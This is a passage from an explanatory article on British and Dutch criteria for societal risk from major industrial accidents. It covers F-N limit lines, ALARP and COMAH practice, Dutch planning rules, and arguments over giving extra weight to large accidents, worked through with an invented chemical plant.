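HSE's guidance for inspectors supplied one by assuming that the point lies on a line with slope −1. On such a line, ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, so N × F is the same everywhere. At the anchor point it is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, which gives

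F(N) = 0.01 / N

The line allows accidents that kill 10 or more people once in 1,000 years, 100 or more once in 10,000 years, and 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. The site with the 5,000-death accident now far exceeds the limit, because the line allows such an accident only once in 500,000 years.

The slope matters more for accidents further from the anchor point. A line through the same point with slope −2, the slope of the Dutch limit line, would allow accidents with 500 or more deaths once in 500,000 years instead of once in 50,000.

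The guidance put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region 100 times below its limit, at F = 0.0001/N. The advisory committee had put its line for negligible risk 1,000 times below its own limit, but that limit was ten times higher than the one in the guidance, so the two lower lines coincide. HSE and the committee thus agreed on which societal risks were too small to pursue.

The invented chemical plant passes the upper line everywhere:

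| N | Plant's F(N) per year | Upper line, 0.01/N | Plant as a share of the upper line | Lower line, 0.0001/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001235 | 0.00333 | 37% | 0.0000333 |
| 20 | 0.000235 | 0.0005 | 47% | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 0.000035 | 0.0001 | 35% | 0.000001 |
| 500 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 25% | 0.0000002 |

Four rows are enough to check the plant against the upper line. The plant's curve is flat between its steps while the line keeps falling, so the two are closest at the end of each flat stretch. At these four points the plant's curve is also 25 to 47 times as high as the lower line, and it stays above that line at every other N up to 500. The whole curve therefore lies in the middle region. The operator may run the plant but must still look for further safety measures, such as the stronger tank, and adopt each one unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate.

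The operator has to check individual risk separately. Suppose the loading-bay fire, which kills three people once in 1,000 years, could only happen while one crew of three was at work. Each of them would face a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of dying from the fire alone, which is already the limit for workers. If four crews shared the work equally, each worker's chance would fall to 1 in 4,000, but the F-N curve would be the same.

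### What inspectors do with societal risk

The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations cover sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Operators of the larger sites must give HSE a safety report, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* describes what assessors should expect it to contain. The operator has to state how many people each representative accident could kill or injure, and must include accidents that are very rare but very deadly. Many operators were reluctant to give these numbers because the reports went on a public register. HSE lets them give ranges instead, such as 20 to 100 deaths, but warns that some may choose a range that is too low, for example by putting an estimate of 50 to 150 deaths in the 20 to 100 band.

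A full F-N curve takes time and expertise to calculate, so HSE gave its inspectors quicker tools. One tool needs little more than the largest number of people a single accident could kill and the frequency of that accident. In its guidance on ALARP decisions, HSE said inspectors could use the result to decide how detailed the operator's risk assessment should be, and how far the costs of a safety measure may exceed its benefits before the operator can refuse it.

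The tools also estimated expected deaths, called "potential loss of life". HSE told inspectors in its guidance to rely on this figure when judging ALARP cases, because researchers had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. HSE set the upper boundary for expected deaths at 75,000 and the lower one at 520. These appear to be deaths per million years, because the area under F = 0.01/N from 1 to 1,000 deaths is 0.075 expected deaths a year, or 75,000 per million years, and the area under the lower line up to 100 deaths is about 520 per million years. The invented plant, with 12,500, again falls between the two boundaries.

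However, the two tests can disagree. A site whose only possible accident kills 5,000 people once in 100,000 years has 50,000 expected deaths per million years. This is below the upper boundary, but the accident's frequency is five times the line's limit for that many deaths.

*Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 COMAH installations exceeded the original criterion. HSE, where O'Donnell worked, had used the safety reports to estimate societal risk around every installation. Some of the estimates may be too high, because in such calculations HSE has to assume that a site holds as much of each dangerous substance as its permit allows, even if the operator normally keeps less.

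Those sites did not have to close. HSE's guidance stated that its policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the risk was purely societal. It asked operators to adopt measures of low or reasonable cost voluntarily, and expected larger improvements only when old plant was due for replacement. The guidance also called the top region "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable". Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, suspect that the non-enforcement policy explains the milder term, though in their experience companies treat the two terms as equivalent.

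This policy seems to conflict with HSE's general principles, under which inspectors should consider large accidents whenever they judge whether a measure's cost is disproportionate. The two may be compatible if societal risk can strengthen the case for a measure that individual risk already supports, but isn't enough by itself to require one. On that reading, an operator above the British limit can expect closer scrutiny in practice, but won't have to shut the site down just for exceeding it.

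### Why planning advice starts from individual risk

HSE also advises local authorities on whether to allow new buildings near hazardous sites. It starts with individual risk, even where its concern is that an accident could kill many people. It calculates the yearly chance that a hypothetical resident would receive a dangerous dose of heat, blast or toxic gas. For most housing, HSE advises against any significant development where this chance is above 10 in a million, and raises no safety objection where it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it considers the size of the development and how vulnerable its residents would be.

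These thresholds are much stricter than the 1 in 10,000 limit for the public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with changing a site that already has neighbours.

The advice takes the number of people into account indirectly. Each supermarket customer faces a tiny individual risk because they spend so little time there, but an accident during opening hours could be a disaster. In 1992 HSE therefore treated a shop with 100 people at its busiest, or a hotel with 25, as equivalent to ten houses. It automatically issued a warning about housing for 25 or more people where the risk was above the upper threshold.

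This method leaves out the people who already live nearby. Suppose a council approves ten housing estates around the same plant, one after another. It gets the same advice on the tenth estate as on the first, although each estate extends the plant's F-N curve further to the right. HSE acknowledged in 1992 that each development adds very little to the national risk, but that all of them together could add a good deal.

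O'Donnell describes an attempt to fix this. HSE ran trials with three local authorities and seven hazardous sites, calculating societal risk for the current population and for the population expected after the authorities' planned development. HSE hoped to introduce the method in 2010 or 2011 if other government departments agreed. Nine years after O'Donnell's paper, Stanley and colleagues reported that there was still no agreement to use societal risk in planning, though in their experience it played a part in some cases, such as schools and hospitals.

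### Mistakes in industry

Companies set their own risk targets, and regulators usually expect these to be at least as strict as HSE's criteria. In their work as safety consultants, Stanley and colleagues found that companies with similar plants sometimes had targets orders of magnitude apart. They didn't conduct a survey, so their evidence doesn't show how common such differences are.

Some errors come from confusing individual risk with societal risk. An engineer may reason that if one person may face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a risk to ten people must be no more than 1 in a million a year. But if ten people each face a risk of 1 in 100,000, all ten are within the individual limit. The societal criterion determines whether an accident that kills them together is tolerable.

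Others apply a limit for a whole site to one accident scenario at a time. Suppose a site has ten possible accidents, each of which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Each accident alone lies exactly on the line F = 0.01/N, but together they give an F(100) of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit.

As a remedy, Stanley and colleagues suggest a stricter line for single scenarios. For existing sites, they start in the middle of the tolerable region, a factor of ten below the upper line, and divide by ten again to leave room for other accidents. This gives a target of 1 in 10,000 a year for an accident that kills one person and about 1 in 30,000 for one that kills three. The loading-bay fire at the invented plant, at 1 in 1,000, is 30 times as frequent as the three-death target allows, although the plant as a whole passes HSE's line. The second division by ten is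 a rule of thumb that assumes about ten comparable accidents per site, so it is stricter than necessary for a plant with four.

### HSE's caveats and the criterion today

HSE called its numbers "merely guidelines", to be applied with common sense rather than as rigid benchmarks. The societal criterion covers one major industrial activity, such as a company's units on a single site. HSE considered it directly applicable only to major industrial installations and said it might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It admitted that F-N curves have drawbacks, but found them helpful "in the absence of much else". Eight years later, O'Donnell wrote that Britain had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk.

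In June 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the tolerability framework to web pages, and that it did not intend to change the principles. By June 2026 the 2001 document had moved to the National Archives, but HSE stated that the principles "have not altered and are still relied on". HSE has, however, withdrawn the guidance that extended the 50-deaths point to a line with slope −1, so anyone who uses F = 0.01/N today relies on an official point and an extrapolation from withdrawn guidance.

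## The Dutch orientation value and how it is used

Dutch authorities compare the F-N curve of a hazardous site with a line that falls much more steeply than the British one, mostly when deciding what people may build nearby. The Dutch term for societal risk is *groepsrisico*, or group risk.

The Dutch are interested in calculated risk in large part because their homes, chemical plants and busy freight routes lie close together. A toxic cloud can endanger people more than a kilometre away, so planners would have to leave large areas empty to keep houses out of reach of every possible accident. A calculated probability lets them build closer where a severe accident is rare enough. Dutch engineers had already used probability to set the height of dikes after the flood of 1953.

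In the late 1970s, Dutch analysts began calculating the risks of hazardous substances in the same way. An early pilot, the COVO study, covered six industrial installations in Rijnmond, the port area around Rotterdam. The government also commissioned studies of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which drivers could buy at filling stations in the middle of towns. A 1983 report from these studies, on LPG carried by inland shipping, still appears in the bibliography of the *Reference Manual Bevt Risk Assessment* (2023), the transport risk manual of RIVM, the national public health institute.

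In the late 1980s the environment ministry made this method general policy. It proposed maximum levels for individual and societal risk, but only the level for individual risk became binding.

### The binding limit for individual risk

Dutch authorities must not allow new homes, schools or hospitals where the individual risk is above 1 in a million a year. The ministry derived this number from the death rate of children aged 10 to 14, the lowest of any age group at about 1 in 10,000 a year, and allowed a hazardous activity to add at most 1 percent to it. A resident's actual risk is usually lower than the calculated risk, because the calculation assumes a person spends the whole year outdoors at one spot.

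For less sensitive buildings, the same number was only a target under Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid transportroutes* (2013), a decree on building near transport routes. Authorities had to take it into account but could depart from it. RIVM's manual lists sports halls, small shops, small offices and houses at a density of no more than two per hectare in this class. The number of people at a place therefore affected even the rule for individual risk.

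The British limit for the public is a hundred times higher than the Dutch limit. HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable if it is below the level at which the Dutch prohibition begins.

### A line with slope −2

For fixed sites, such as chemical plants, the Dutch line for societal risk is

F(N) = 0.001 / N², for N of 10 or more

Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (2024), a guide for municipal and provincial officials in South Holland, gives three points on the orientation value: 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. The value therefore falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. Ministerie van VROM's *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a 2006 report by the environment ministry's inspectorate, justifies this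 on the grounds that larger accidents disrupt society out of proportion to the number of deaths.

For roads, railways, waterways and pipelines, the line is ten times higher than for fixed sites, F(N) = 0.01/N², and it applies to each kilometre of the route. Under RIVM's manual, analysts judge a route by the kilometre with the highest societal risk. A long route can therefore carry much more risk than a single plant. If ten kilometres of railway each lay exactly on the transport line, they would together cause an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years on average, a hundred times the frequency on the line for fixed sites.

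The hypothetical chemical plant with four possible accidents, which passed the British line everywhere, is far above the Dutch one:

| N | Plant's F(N) per year | Dutch line, 0.001/N² | Plant as a multiple of the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000235 | 0.0000025 | 94 |
| 100 | 0.000035 | 0.0000001 | 350 |
| 500 | 0.000005 | 0.000000004 | 1,250 |

The loading-bay fire is missing from the table because it kills only three people. Dutch calculations also leave out a site's own workers, so the fire wouldn't count anyway if the three were employees. The multiples for the larger accidents apply only if everyone killed is from outside the plant.

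Officials in South Holland call the largest such multiple the exceedance factor, and for this plant it is 1,250. To bring the tank burst down to the line, the operator would have to cut its frequency from once in 200,000 years to no more than once in 250 million years. Alternatively, the authorities could keep the surroundings so empty that a burst at its present frequency would kill no more than 14 people. Moving people away has a large effect because the frequency allowed by the line is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths.

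### From a proposed limit to a duty to account

In 1993 the environment minister defined the line as an orientation value, which authorities weigh when they decide whether a development is acceptable given its risks. They may allow a risk above the line if they give reasons. In principle, a municipality could therefore approve houses next to the invented plant despite the factor of 1,250, as long as the individual risk at the houses was below 1 in a million.

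The rules on giving reasons became stricter after a fireworks depot exploded in a residential area of Enschede in May 2000 and killed 23 people. *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), the decree on fixed sites, required authorities to account for societal risk when they granted an environmental permit or approved a land-use plan near a site. They had to state the risk and describe possible and planned measures to reduce it. The duty applied only to new decisions, so an existing plant above the line could continue until it needed a new decision.

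The 2013 transport decree set out the duty in more detail. For a plan within 200 metres of a route, the authority had to report:

- how many people were in the area already, how many the existing plans would add, and how many the new plan would add;
- the societal risk compared with the orientation value, and how much the new buildings contributed to it;
- the measures it had considered to reduce the risk, and those it had adopted;
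- alternative developments with a lower societal risk, with their advantages and disadvantages.

It also had to discuss how the emergency services could fight a disaster on the route and how people in new buildings could get to safety. The safety region, which runs the fire brigade and disaster response, had to get a chance to advise.

An authority could skip the four items if the societal risk stayed below a tenth of the orientation value, or if the plan raised the risk by no more than 10 percent and the total stayed within the value. The second exemption allowed small increases to add up without a full account. Suppose a stretch of railway starts at half the orientation value, and a council approves a series of housing plans that each raise the risk by 10 percent. After seven plans the risk is at 97 percent of the value, and the council doesn't have to give a full account until the eighth.

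Many officials treated the orientation value as a fixed norm, which the national government had not intended. The ministry's inspectorate found that they often considered any risk below the line acceptable and stopped looking for ways to reduce it. Some allowed new building until the risk reached the line. Others paid the calculation little attention. The inspectorate examined older environmental permits for sites above the line, and nearly three-quarters of them did not mention societal risk in either the reasoning or the conditions.

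### From thirteen sites to one

The inspectorate's 2006 report also counted how many of the 168 most hazardous sites, those whose operators had to submit a safety report, exceeded the orientation value. Based on reports from around 2001, 13 were possibly above it. On 1 January 2006 there were five, and by March only one, the Chemelot industrial park in the south of the country.

| What happened to the 13 sites | Number |
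|---|---|
| The operator took technical measures | 6 |
| Analysts recalculated the risk | 5 |
| The company split up | 1 |
| The site was still above the line | 1 |

Fewer than half of the sites that dropped below the line did so because their operators had made them safer, for example by storing less of a dangerous substance. None did so because buildings around them had been cleared. The inspectorate also warned that policy had changed since Enschede, so the figures for 2001 and 2006 weren't fully comparable.

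The recalculations could make a large difference because analysts had a lot of freedom in choosing their assumptions. Some assumed that a site held as much of each substance as its permit allowed, while others used the average amount. They also differed on whether to count workers at neighbouring companies. At a fertiliser plant in IJmuiden, the curve changed considerably depending on whether those workers were counted, and authorities accepted both versions in practice.

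Splitting a company in two lowers each company's calculated risk without making the neighbours any safer. Suppose a site has two tanks, each with an 8 in 100 million chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. Their combined chance of 16 in 100 million exceeds the Dutch orientation value, which is 10 in 100 million for that number of deaths. If the owner sells one tank to another company, both companies fall below the value. The inspectorate described such a case at a Shell chemical plant in Rotterdam and recommended adding up the risks of all companies on an industrial estate.

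Chemelot exceeded the line by much less than the invented plant did. At the three frequencies for which the inspectorate tabulated deaths, Chemelot's curve was at most 1.6 times as high as the line. The site furthest above the line in the 2001 figures, a Huntsman plant in Rotterdam, had a calculated chance of 1 in a million a year of killing 100 people, ten times the frequency on the line.

### Comparing the British and Dutch lines

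The two lines look very different side by side:

| Deaths, N or more | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² | Dutch line is stricter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year | 10,000 |

The ratio of the two formulas is 10 × N, so it grows in proportion to the number of deaths, N. This does not mean Dutch plants are a hundred to ten thousand times safer than British ones.

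Neither line forces a plant to close. A government can more easily set a strict number if exceeding it only requires an explanation, as it does in the Netherlands.

British operators must also meet the ALARP test below the line, so a plant may end up far below it even though the line is high. The test may have less effect where the risk is purely societal, because HSE didn't enforce improvements there. Dutch operators have other duties too, such as using the best available techniques. The position of either line is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a typical plant.

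The frequencies that analysts compare with the lines also differ. One important accident is a BLEVE (boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion), in which a tank of pressurised liquid bursts and the contents turn to vapour almost at once. If the vapour ignites, it forms a fireball. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) points out that HSE used a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for a BLEVE at a fixed installation, while the Dutch method gave one 40 to 140 times lower.

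British and Dutch analysts assume different frequencies for the same BLEVE. For a BLEVE that kills 10 people, this difference is about as large as the gap between the two countries' lines, so the same tank could be right at the limit in both. For a BLEVE that kills 100 people, the Dutch line would still be about 7 to 25 times stricter after correcting for the frequencies.

The Dutch method estimates greater harm from the fireball itself. For a large LPG road tanker, its formula for burns gave a radius of 200 metres within which more than half of the people would die, compared with 130 metres under HSE's formula, so the Dutch circle has 2.4 times the area. A proper comparison would apply both methods in full to the same plant, because correcting a single number could mislead in either direction.

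Accident records can't settle the matter either. If all 168 of the most hazardous Dutch sites lay on the Dutch line, an accident with 100 or more deaths would happen about once in 60,000 years. If they lay on the British line, it would happen about once in 60 years. A few decades without such an accident would be weak evidence that the sites were below the British line and almost no evidence about the Dutch one.

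### Whether the calculation became a ritual

Before 2006, Dutch consultants used different software and could reach very different results for the same site. This was a problem because the Netherlands had a binding limit on individual risk, so a shift of a few metres on the map could decide whether someone was allowed to build a house. The government therefore prescribed one program, SAFETI-NL, and a manual that fixed most of the inputs.

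Van Xanten and colleagues, all members or staff of the government's advisory Hazardous Substances Council, argue that this method gives little information about how safe a site is. In their title, they call Dutch practice a ritual. They support their argument with a detailed study of a BLEVE (boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion) at an LPG filling station.

The explosion frequency was hard to trace, but it eventually proved to come from three studies from 1969 to 1975, mainly of steam vessels. The COVO study then reduced the failure frequency by a factor of at least ten without a thorough argument. Decades later the prescribed method still relied on this reduction, although Britain was using more recent data.

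The results looked stable only because the manual didn't let analysts change the inputs. For a filling station supplied by tankers without heat-resistant cladding, the method put the boundary of the 1 in a million zone 50 metres from the filling point. The boundary would move to 100 metres if a BLEVE during unloading were 50 percent more likely, and to 190 metres if it were ten times as likely. British and Dutch estimates of the frequency differ by a factor of 40 or more, so the official 50 metres is much less certain than it looks on a map.

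The method also left out most of what an operator did to prevent accidents. It used the same failure frequency for a pressure vessel at a filling station as for one at a large chemical plant, and it excluded human error and collisions on the assumption that standard precautions were in place. An operator who trained staff better or inspected tanks more often would usually get the same F-N curve. The method assumed that people would escape the heat within 20 seconds, whether they were office workers or residents of a nursing home.

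RIVM, which maintains the method, defended it in the same volume. In *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) responded to the Council's 2010 evaluation. They reported that calculations had become much more uniform, that officials could check an operator's input files with the same software, and that officials and operators argued less about the method. They added that an analyst could propose a better model for a particular site, though only two people had tried in five years. RIVM rejected one request for lack of information and found the other, a model of burning gas jets, well supported.

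However, they conceded much of the criticism. The failure frequencies rested on limited data, the method took little account of preventive measures, and updating it was slow because a new version required a change in the law and could make land unusable for building. They also noted that about 190 organisations held a licence for the software, while Dutch analysts carried out only about 250 risk calculations a year. A licence required one employee to take a four-day course, but most users then had very little practice, and the quality of their work varied widely.

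The two groups mostly agree about the facts but disagree about how much uniformity matters. RIVM has the better case on individual risk, because a binding limit should treat two landowners in the same situation alike. Its case is weaker for the orientation value, which authorities may exceed if they give reasons. Since that value is a starting point for discussion, the calculation can be less uniform if it then reflects how the operator runs the site. With fixed failure frequencies, a Dutch F-N curve depends mostly on which substances a site holds and how many people live nearby. A planner can use it to choose between two locations for a housing estate, but not to judge whether the plant next door is well run.

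The Council wanted to keep risk calculation. It suggested, among other things, showing planners the probability and the consequences of serious accidents separately instead of combining them straight away in a curve. Planners could then see which accident to guard against, for instance by leaving room for an escape route.

### What changed in 2024

The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, merged many Dutch laws on building and the environment. It kept the binding limit of 1 in a million for individual risk. For societal risk it introduced attention areas, zones where, without extra measures, an accident could harm people even indoors. There are separate areas for fires, explosions and toxic clouds.

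The infrastructure ministry explained the reasons in memos published with Ministerie van IenW's *Kamerbrief aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023). Both chambers of parliament had wanted something simpler than the societal-risk calculation. According to the ministry, only specialists could understand the calculation, and administrators often failed to account for the risk, which the calculation was meant to help them do. A map with a contour around a plant is much easier to read than a graph with two logarithmic axes.

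A municipality may build in an attention area but must consider safety early in its planning, for example by placing a school at the far end of a new district. It can also require stronger buildings within a fire or explosion area. Attention areas apply only to new developments.

Unlike an F-N curve, the map doesn't show how likely the accident is. Industry and the associations of provinces and municipalities wanted to leave out places where the individual risk was below 1 in 100 million a year, so that the areas would cover only risks that mattered. The ministry refused, arguing that a municipality needs to know how far even an unlikely accident can reach, because a simple change to the layout may protect a whole district. For planning decisions, it did keep a limit of 1,500 metres for toxic clouds, since a municipality can do little beyond that distance. The public map shows the full area,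 and the ministry chose a neutral colour for it to avoid alarming people.

Dutch institutions give different accounts of what happened to the orientation value. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the national institute for public safety (NIPV), states that attention areas replace group risk. According to an overview on Omgevingsweb, authorities must still consider, weigh and justify group risk, but in a less technical form. When the government consulted on the new rules, Impuls Omgevingsveiligheid, a programme for authorities that deal with external safety, asked it to keep the terms "group risk" and "orientation value".

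The South Holland guide largely resolves the disagreement. According to the province, the explanatory notes to the new national decree let authorities keep using the orientation value as a reference, but not as a limit. The decree still requires authorities to consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. Attention areas have replaced the F-N curve as the usual starting point, but an authority may still calculate the curve and compare it with the orientation value.

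South Holland, the province that includes the port of Rotterdam, requires a municipality to calculate the F-N curve if a development in an attention area might push societal risk above the orientation value. If the curve does exceed the value, the municipality must consider building elsewhere, lower-risk designs, protection for the buildings, measures at the plant and the advice of the safety region. It must also describe the risk that remains after these measures. The province chose the mildest of the three kinds of instruction available under the Act, so a municipality that has considered all of this may still decide to build.

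## Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

The Dutch line falls twice as steeply as the British one on logarithmic axes. Every accident on a line with slope −1 contributes the same expected deaths, and TU Delft calls such a line risk neutral. Anyone who draws a steeper line needs a reason to treat 100 deaths in one accident as worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents.

The usual reason for a steeper line is that large accidents do harm beyond the deaths. Residents lose trust in the authorities, a town loses many of its people at once, and the emergency services can't cope. Supporters assume that this extra harm grows faster than the number of deaths, and argue that a regulator should count it like any other harm and that a steeper line is a way to do so. Each of these claims can be challenged, and the last has a problem that affects lines of every slope.

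### Harm beyond the deaths

Some accidents clearly matter more to a country than their death toll would suggest. Dutch traffic kills about 650 people a year, or 25 every two weeks, yet the Enschede explosion, which killed 23, led to stricter rules on societal risk. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy* gives as one reason for limiting societal risk that an accident with many deaths can shock a nation, while many small accidents can go largely unnoticed.

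The reaction to an accident doesn't necessarily depend on how many people it kills. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, examined proposals to set the social cost of an accident that kills N people at N raised to some power, usually greater than 1. They drew on several empirical studies and concluded that no function of N alone was justified, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it hardened opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter regulation. The formula would give that accident a social cost of zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A coach crash that kills 40 people may have little effect on later policy if everybody understands how it happened.

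The other kinds of extra harm also depend on more than N. A hundred deaths could destroy a village of 300 people but not a city of a million. If patients die because an accident overwhelms the hospitals, those deaths already belong in N, so an analyst who also gives the accident extra weight for them counts them twice.

Large accidents therefore cause harm that a count of deaths leaves out, but N is a poor measure of it. An analyst could estimate some of that harm directly, such as how many people would have to leave their homes.

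### What people choose in experiments

A regulator might still use a steeper line because the public wants one. Suppose one safety programme would prevent an accident that kills 100 people once a century, and another would prevent an accident that kills one person every year. Each would save one life a year on average. People averse to large accidents would choose the first programme, even if it cost somewhat more.

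In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) notes that many government agencies give large accidents extra weight to reflect society's aversion to them, although nobody had shown that lay people wanted this. In two experimental tasks, lay people and hazard experts evaluated options that could kill between one and 100 people. Neither group showed risk aversion in its decisions.

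By contrast, Jongejan cites work by Hubert and colleagues (1991) in which decision makers typically gave larger accidents more weight. Psychologists have also found that "dread", which includes the potential for catastrophe, helps explain how risky people think a hazard is. But someone can find nuclear power more frightening than driving and still want the government to spend its money where it saves the most lives. Rheinberger's experiments are closer to a regulator's question because his participants had to make decisions about deaths.

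Surveys about personal safety can't settle whether one large accident is worse than many small ones. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, research for HSE, describes a study that focused on people's own safety and used a "risk-risk" design, in which people trade one risk against another instead of against money. Such a study can show that someone fears one kind of death more than another, but not whether they want officials to prevent one accident with 100 deaths before 100 accidents with one death each.

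So a regulator can't assume that the public wants a slope steeper than −1 for accidents with up to 100 deaths. The experiments are much weaker evidence about accidents with thousands of deaths, where the two national lines differ most.

### Whether a regulator should count the reaction

Giving large accidents extra weight can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator has enough money to prevent either one accident with 100 deaths or 150 accidents with one death each. If it weights each accident by the square of its deaths, the large accident counts as 10,000 and the small ones total 150. It therefore prevents the large accident, and 50 more people die than if it had prevented the small ones. Someone who thinks officials have a duty to save as many lives as possible will reject this choice, however strongly the public would react to the large accident.

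The objection is strongest when alarm is the only reason for the extra weight. It is weaker when the accident would also do lasting damage to survivors, because other harms still matter even if there is a duty to save lives. If a large accident would force 50,000 people out of their homes, a regulator has a good reason to spend more on preventing it.

Keeney (1980), in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*, separates the direct personal impact of deaths from their indirect impact on society. He models preferences for each impact separately, then combines the models. A regulator who uses this method has to say how much weight the indirect impact gets. A limit line with a slope of −2 combines both impacts in one number, so a critic can't tell whether that number reflects evacuations, public anger or something else.

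### Two formulas for weighting large accidents

The simplest formula raises the number of deaths in each accident to a power α, multiplies by the frequency, and adds up the results:

weighted harm per year = f(1) × 1^α + f(2) × 2^α + f(3) × 3^α + …

With α = 1 this is expected deaths. With α = 2, one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each. The choice can change which safety measure looks best. For the hypothetical chemical plant with four possible accidents, the shares of the total are:

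| Scenario | Deaths | Share with α = 1 | Share with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the loading bay | 3 | 24% | 0.5% |
| Pipe rupture | 20 | 32% | 5% |
| Tank leak | 100 | 24% | 18% |
| Tank burst | 500 | 20% | 76% |

An operator who could eliminate only one of these accidents would choose the pipe rupture when α = 1 and the tank burst when α = 2.

α measures aversion to large accidents. Analysts often call it a measure of risk aversion, but Jongejan, following work by Tim Bedford, explains that this is a mistake because risk aversion is an attitude to uncertainty. Somebody who knew for certain that 100 people would die could still prefer that they die in separate accidents. Bedford therefore treats the number of accidents of each size as a separate quantity with its own disutility, a number for how bad an outcome is. Expected disutility reduces to a weighted sum like the one above when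 accidents are rare and the badness of one size of accident doesn't depend on how many of another size occur. This independence assumption may be wrong, since a regulator might be less willing to tolerate an accident with ten deaths after a series of smaller ones.

The second formula is the Dutch flood committee's sum of expected deaths E and k standard deviations σ, with k = 3, which it compares with a national limit:

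E + k × σ ≤ 100 × β

The policy factor β is larger for voluntary and beneficial activities. TU Delft gives values of 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for a factory or LPG station.

TU Delft compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person with a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. Adding three standard deviations to the expected deaths (k = 3) gives totals of 0.31 and 3.0. The second system counts as about ten times worse because its standard deviation is about ten times larger.

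This formula leads to a slope of −2. If an accident always kills N people and has a small yearly probability p, σ is close to N × √p, so capping σ limits p to a value proportional to 1/N². TU Delft shows that with k = 3, 1,000 sites and β = 0.03, the formula reproduces the Dutch line for chemical sites, 0.001/N².

The match offers little independent support for the Dutch line, because the match depends on the choice of β. With the value of 0.01 that TU Delft lists for factories, the line would be nine times stricter. Jongejan says the policy factor is there "to make ends meet". The line also began as a criterion for LPG filling stations, and Dutch authorities later applied it to other hazardous sites.

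The standard deviation can also give absurd results, because it measures variation and not harm. An activity with an even chance of killing 100 people each year has a total of 50 + 3 × 50 = 200. One that kills 100 people every year is plainly worse, but its total is only 100 because it has no variation. For a single possible accident of fixed size, this reversal can occur only if the worse activity's yearly probability of an accident is above about two-thirds. Rare industrial accidents are therefore unaffected, but the formula shouldn't be treated as a general account of what makes accidents bad.

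### Industry and floods

Dutch policy has treated large accidents inconsistently. When Jongejan wrote in 2008, it gave extra weight to large accidents in industry but not in cost-benefit analyses of flood defences. His example values one death at 1 million euros. An accident with 100 deaths then counts as 100 million euros under the flood method, but would count as 10 billion if the value rose with the square of the number of deaths.

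Squaring the number of deaths would greatly increase the estimated loss from a real flood. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,100 people in 2005 and caused 138 billion dollars of damage. At 1 million dollars per death, the deaths would add 1.1 billion dollars, less than one percent of the damage. If the number of deaths were squared first, they would add 1.2 trillion dollars, almost nine times the damage. Dutch planners who squared flood deaths would design dikes almost entirely to prevent deaths.

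Differences in cost explain part of the gap between the two policies. Jongejan argues that limits on societal risk should differ where the cost of reducing risk differs, and the government let Schiphol airport exceed the line for industrial sites because meeting it would have cost too much. If safety is more expensive behind a dike than beside a chemical plant, a government that values all deaths alike may reasonably accept more flood risk. This explains why the levels of risk differ, but not why 100 deaths from an explosion should count for more than 100 deaths from a flood.

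The government could remove the inconsistency by changing either its industrial policy or its flood policy. Jongejan mentions replacing the industrial limits with expected deaths, but doubts that a risk-neutral evaluation would capture the anxiety large accidents cause. He also suggests giving decision makers both the financial balance and the F-N curves and letting them weigh the two. Dutch flood policy has since moved closer to the industrial approach. According to TU Delft, planners used the committee's principles, which include a limit on societal risk, to derive proposals for new flood standards. New standards based on risk assessment took effect in 2017.

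### How a limit line can favour the worse activity

A regulator who has settled on the right weight for large accidents may still be unable to express it with a limit line. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The first problem appears when we compare two activities with the British line, F = 0.01/N. Activity X has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year. The limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, so X fails. Activity Y's curve is at 90 percent of the line for every N from 1 to 1,000, where the curve ends, so Y passes.

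| | Activity X | Activity Y |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point relative to the line | 200% | 90% |
| Verdict | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.02 | 0.067 |
| Weighted harm with α = 2 | 2 | 17.9 |
| Expected deaths plus three standard deviations | 4.3 | 12.8 |

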